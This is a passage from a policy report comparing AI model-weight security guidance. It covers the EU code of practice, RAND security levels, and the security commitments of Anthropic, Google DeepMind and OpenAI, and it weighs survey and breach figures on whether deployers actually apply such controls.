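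Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues that disclosure isn't enough. It prefers the approach of New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, which required companies to have reasonable cyber security protections. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into standards and hold companies to them. The vagueness of voluntary guidance would then matter less, because agencies could develop it into precise rules.

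#### The European Union

In the EU, the AI Act imposes the binding duty, and following the code of practice is one way to meet it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may show compliance by other means, and that the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The code's security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, as WilmerHale's *Another EU AI Act Milestone* (2025) notes, so it does not apply to a hospital or a company with a fraud model.

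ASIS International reports that signatories must protect their models and the physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised release throughout each model's life. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased parameters and defending against insider threats among the measures that follow from this goal.

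The code's appendix on security is much closer to the 2024 deployment sheet than the British code is. It calls for a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption in storage and in transit, and limits on who and what can access them. It also calls for background checks on staff with access, which the sheet leaves out. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt.

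An earlier draft of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) made RAND's SL3 the minimum. The final version is weaker because it lets each company choose its own goal, but it keeps RAND's idea that a company should say whom it is defending against. In the joint documents, the agencies instead ask organisations to consider their own risk tolerance and threat profile. The code also says that appropriate measures must often be at least the state of the art, a higher standard than "as feasible".

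CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that contributed to the 2023 guidelines, thinks the EU chapter may indicate which practices will shape global expectations. Some of that may already be happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for frontier developers. It draws mainly on the EU chapter, and then on existing company policies and SB 53. The joint guidance isn't among the main sources it lists.

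### What three contributors have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all contributed to the 2023 guidelines, have each published a framework with commitments on security.

Anthropic cites the joint guidance most directly. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to aligning its security standard for more dangerous models with existing guidance "where appropriate", including RAND's report on weights and the 2024 deployment sheet. When it first applied that standard, on 22 May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outbound data. The sheet includes two-person approval but not limits on outbound data, which are in RAND's report.

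Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. DeepMind says it is referring to RAND's principles rather than the specific measures RAND lists, which makes the commitment easier to keep as technology changes but harder for outsiders to check.

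OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of control for highly capable models, such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. It doesn't tie them to RAND's levels or appear to rely on the joint documents.

Companies can change the level of security they promise. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic applied its stricter standard, it revised its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company may have had good reasons, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but any customer who had relied on the earlier wording had no say in the change.

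It is also hard to know how much credit the agencies deserve. Anthropic might require two people to approve access because the NSA suggested it, because RAND did, or because its security staff had used the same rule in earlier jobs. The three companies contributed to the 2023 guidelines, so any overlap may reflect what they were already doing.

### Policies and working controls

Ordinary deployers are a better test of the guidance because they have fewer security experts and more to learn from it, but the available figures provide little evidence about them. The UK government reports that 80 percent of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed its plan for a code and a standard. That figure measures opinion among those who chose to respond, and a company that supports a code may not apply any of it.

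IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* comes closer to measuring practice. It covers 600 organisations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen percent of them, or about 78, reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The group is small, and IBM sells security products. Every organisation in the study had also already had a breach, so the figures probably overstate the problem at ordinary companies.

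The same report shows that organisations with a policy often don't check that staff follow it. Sixty-three percent of the organisations had no finished policy on governing AI. Of those that did, only 34 percent regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission. Together these figures imply that about one organisation in eight had a finished policy and regularly checked for unapproved tools.

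Neither the consultation nor IBM's study measures whether anyone uses the joint documents. A questionnaire would be a poor way to find out, because a security manager can truthfully answer that the company restricts access to its weights even if 200 people have access. An auditor would learn more by asking for a list of every copy of the weights and a log of the last ten times somebody opened one, including who approved each access.
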